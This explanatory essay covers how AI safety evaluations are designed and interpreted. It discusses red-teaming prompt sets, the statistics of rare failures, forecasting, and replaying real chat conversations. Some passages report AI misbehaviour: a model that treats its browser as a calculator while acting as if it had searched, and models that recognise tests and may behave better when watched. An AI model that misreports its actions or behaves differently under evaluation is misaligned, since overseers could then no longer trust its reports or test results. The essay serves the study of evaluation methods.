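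They trained a small network to recognise these gaps, treating ordinary mistakes and attacked texts as the same thing. When the system detects a mistake, it replaces the answer with the average of the other models' answers. On long film reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.9% to 96.6% on ordinary texts and from 22.9% to 94.0% on attacked ones.

Nearly all of the large gain on ordinary texts could have come from replacing the older network, because one of the other models, RoBERTa, scored 96.5% on its own. When the target was BERT and the texts were short reviews, consulting the other models raised accuracy on ordinary texts only from 88.6% to 89.8%. Nguyen-Son and colleagues don't report what share of the ordinary mistakes their system detected.

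Their experiments also show that a detector trained on the wording of attacked texts can be narrow. A large version of BERT distinguished attacked film reviews from originals 92.7% of the time when the attack often reused the same word replacements. When no replacement appeared twice, its accuracy fell to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. It had far fewer training examples in the second test, which must explain part of the drop, but comparing the models' answers still worked 89.6% of the time. BERT had apparently learned the substitutions the attack used most often, which would not help it detect a mistake on an unaltered review.

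Comparing models' answers doesn't catch mistakes that all the models make. AddSent's misleading sentences fooled many reading systems with different designs, and models trained on similar data may misread the same dialect or sarcasm. If they all give the same wrong answer, a developer who relies on disagreement to find errors has no reason to check it.

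## Safety test prompts compared with real conversations

Before releasing a chat model, developers send it requests it should refuse, such as for instructions on making a poison, and count how often it complies. They call this red teaming. The prompts are adversarial examples, and some are strings found by automated search that don't look like anything a user would type. Developers publish the results as evidence of how the model will behave with the public. The strength of this evidence depends on how the prompts relate to real conversations.

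*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use sets of safety test prompts. It describes the prompts as designed to provoke failures rather than to capture what people naturally do. The prompts may not resemble real hostile use either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) says that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

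### How far the prompts are from ordinary requests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two widely used public prompt sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones, the average similarity was 0.18 within the prompt sets and 0.057 between the prompts and the real queries. A measure based on sentence embeddings gave nearly the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group.

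Some of this gap would appear in any such comparison, because harmful requests cover a few subjects while users ask about everything. Even two random real queries may have little in common. Kaur doesn't report the similarity among the real queries, which would show how much of the gap comes from their variety. By another measure, the two prompt sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a good result on one set may not carry over to the other.

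The comparison also does not measure how closely the test prompts resemble real hostile requests, as Kaur acknowledges. The prompts could differ greatly from ordinary use but still resemble real attacks, which is what their designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real hostile requests, and Kaur knows of none.

### What 520 safe answers show

AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them safely, and we want to know whether it fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. The chance of seeing no failures is

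at 1 in 1,000: 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594

at 1 in 2,000: 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.771

The likelihood ratio is 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean the result favours neither rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the worse rate at 44%.

The same 520 answers are much stronger evidence about common failures. The last column of the table shows how many safe answers are needed to reach a ratio of 0.1.

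| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 safe answers | Belief in the worse rate, starting from 50% | Safe answers needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for common failures and nearly useless for rare ones, which seems right. The paper also claims that at a failure rate of 1 in 100, a perfect result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This comparison is less helpful because both results count in the model's favour. A model with that failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for a lower rate.

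These calculations assume that each prompt is drawn at random from the deployment distribution, but AdvBench's prompts were not. Zero failures in 520 random draws would rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 1 in 174. Zero failures on AdvBench supports that limit, at best, only for prompts like AdvBench's. The failure rate in deployment could be lower, because most users never ask for anything dangerous, or higher, if the model fails on requests that AdvBench leaves out. For example, the model might give parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine, and a set of hostile prompts would be unlikely to include their question.

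The prompts may not be independent either. Testers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

The harm rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged harmful for 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A user receives one response at a time, so the share of harmful responses would be closer to a user's risk.

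### What a deliberate search can show

A search for failures doesn't have to sample prompts in proportion to how often people use them. One reproducible failure shows that the model can fail that way, however many other prompts it answers safely, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Similarly, the time that the contractors took to find injuries a fiction filter missed didn't give the filter's failure rate on ordinary stories.

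A search that finds no failures can also be informative if it would usually find them in an unsafe model but rarely in a safe one. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a team of testers finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they find none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, which lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team would instead find a failure in 85% of safe models, finding none lowers the chance only to 40%.

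We can't tell these two teams apart from an attack success rate on one model. To judge how much evidence a failed search provides, testers would also have to run the same search on a model known to have the fault and on an acceptably safe one. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how often their searches find those faults.

### Correcting for a biased search

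A search can give a failure rate if the searcher knows how much it has distorted the sample. Importance sampling does this by giving each failure a weight:

failure rate = average over all the inputs tried of (frequency in use / frequency in the search), counting 0 where the model doesn't fail

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains an odd phrase, and the model fails on a fifth of those requests and on no others. The true failure rate is 2 in a million, so random sampling would need about 500,000 requests to find one failure. A tester who suspects the phrase could try 1,000 requests and put it in half of them. About 100 would fail. Each failure would be weighted by the phrase's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is also 2 in a million.

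Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model choose one particular token as its next output. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

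Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling, both using gradients to find inputs that made the target output more likely. They also tried two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers without having to find a failure. The better of these splits the numbers from each run into two parts, then combines each first part with every second part. If the parts vary independently, 65,536 runs can stand in for about 4.3 billion. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it depends on the search finding some failures. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could still work where the search finds none.

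Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each input occurs. Wu and Hilton knew this because they had defined the inputs themselves, for example as strings of English words drawn independently. Nobody has a formula for how often users will type each possible input. A single token is also much simpler than the harmful answers developers worry about, which can run to many sentences.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

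A chat model may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it usually refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer to each query in a small test, then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by about the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

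| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries might see no harmful answers, yet could forecast that one query in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time. Even if each query had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one from 500,000 queries would be 39%.

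Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

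Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating *p* for harmful answers in general requires sampling many answers to every query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate it with fewer samples. The method creates unsafe versions of the model, samples harmful answers from them, and corrects for how much more likely those versions are to give such answers. It estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query, but not how often people send that query.

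The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, as they did in the experiments, where one language model wrote them all. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past conversations or a small trial release instead, but they note that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a new model. They chose not to search for the worst query, partly because a search can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". A search can also miss failures that do come up if it covers the wrong queries.

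### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get prompts at roughly the rate of use by taking them from use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI in five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from recent use of an existing model, after removing details that identify the user.
2. Cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
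3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and use the rate of each as the forecast.
5. After release, check real conversations in the same way and compare.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It reported that half of the forecast rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release.

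Williams and colleagues compared replaying conversations with a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rate later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The older test did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Its prompts were also written by users, so each one was realistic, but selecting them for past failures made the collection a poor guide to the next model's behaviour.

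Replaying did less well when compared with assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replaying gave the closer estimate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no more accurate on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where rates changed substantially, but developers don't know beforehand which rates those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between their test software and the live system, which they say they have since addressed. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

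Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations would have revealed it before release. A set of harmful requests probably wouldn't have revealed it, because the misbehaviour doesn't depend on the user asking for anything harmful.

OpenAI also looks for ordinary misbehaviour in past conversations by finding places where the user's mood worsens. Conversations where this happened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for models. The method should help reviewers find problems sooner, but it produces another selected sample and will miss errors that users don't notice.

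Replaying real conversations can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. People may also use a more capable model differently. Outsiders can't check the results against the private conversations.

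### Older public conversations as a substitute

People outside the company can replay public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old chats, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to long tasks with tools, which hardly appear in WildChat.

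Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from several companies, and found that ordinary conversations ranked them in almost the same order as an artificial test using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to draw out serious misbehaviour. Eleven models were in both tests, and 53 of the 55 pairs of these models came out in the same order.

The agreement between the two tests could mean that ordinary and provoked misbehaviour share a cause. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, rather than the rare and serious ones it was built to find. Another possible explanation is that newer models do better on both tests. The agreement supports using either test to rank models, but it doesn't show that fixing the faults Petri finds would reduce ordinary misbehaviour.

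### When the model recognises a test

A chat model might behave better when a prompt looks artificial, unlike a classifier of film reviews. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

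Williams and colleagues also monitored the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering, to see how often it mentioned being tested without being asked. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the model wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

More recent models also sometimes write that they have recognised a test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises tests less often, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

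*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says this awareness has already affected results. OpenAI's version of the post cites Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as examples.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, its failure rate in testing will be 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in real use will be 0.95%, which is 95 times higher. More test prompts of the same kind would only measure the 0.01% more precisely. However, a real model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour at all.

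Replaying conversations removes many of the clues, but it is harder when the model works with files, programs and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed a language model judge a real session and an imitation and asked which was real. The judge picked the imitation as the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past responses.

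Testers still have to invent situations for failures too rare to appear in past conversations. The tests for the rarest and most serious failures are therefore likely to be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.
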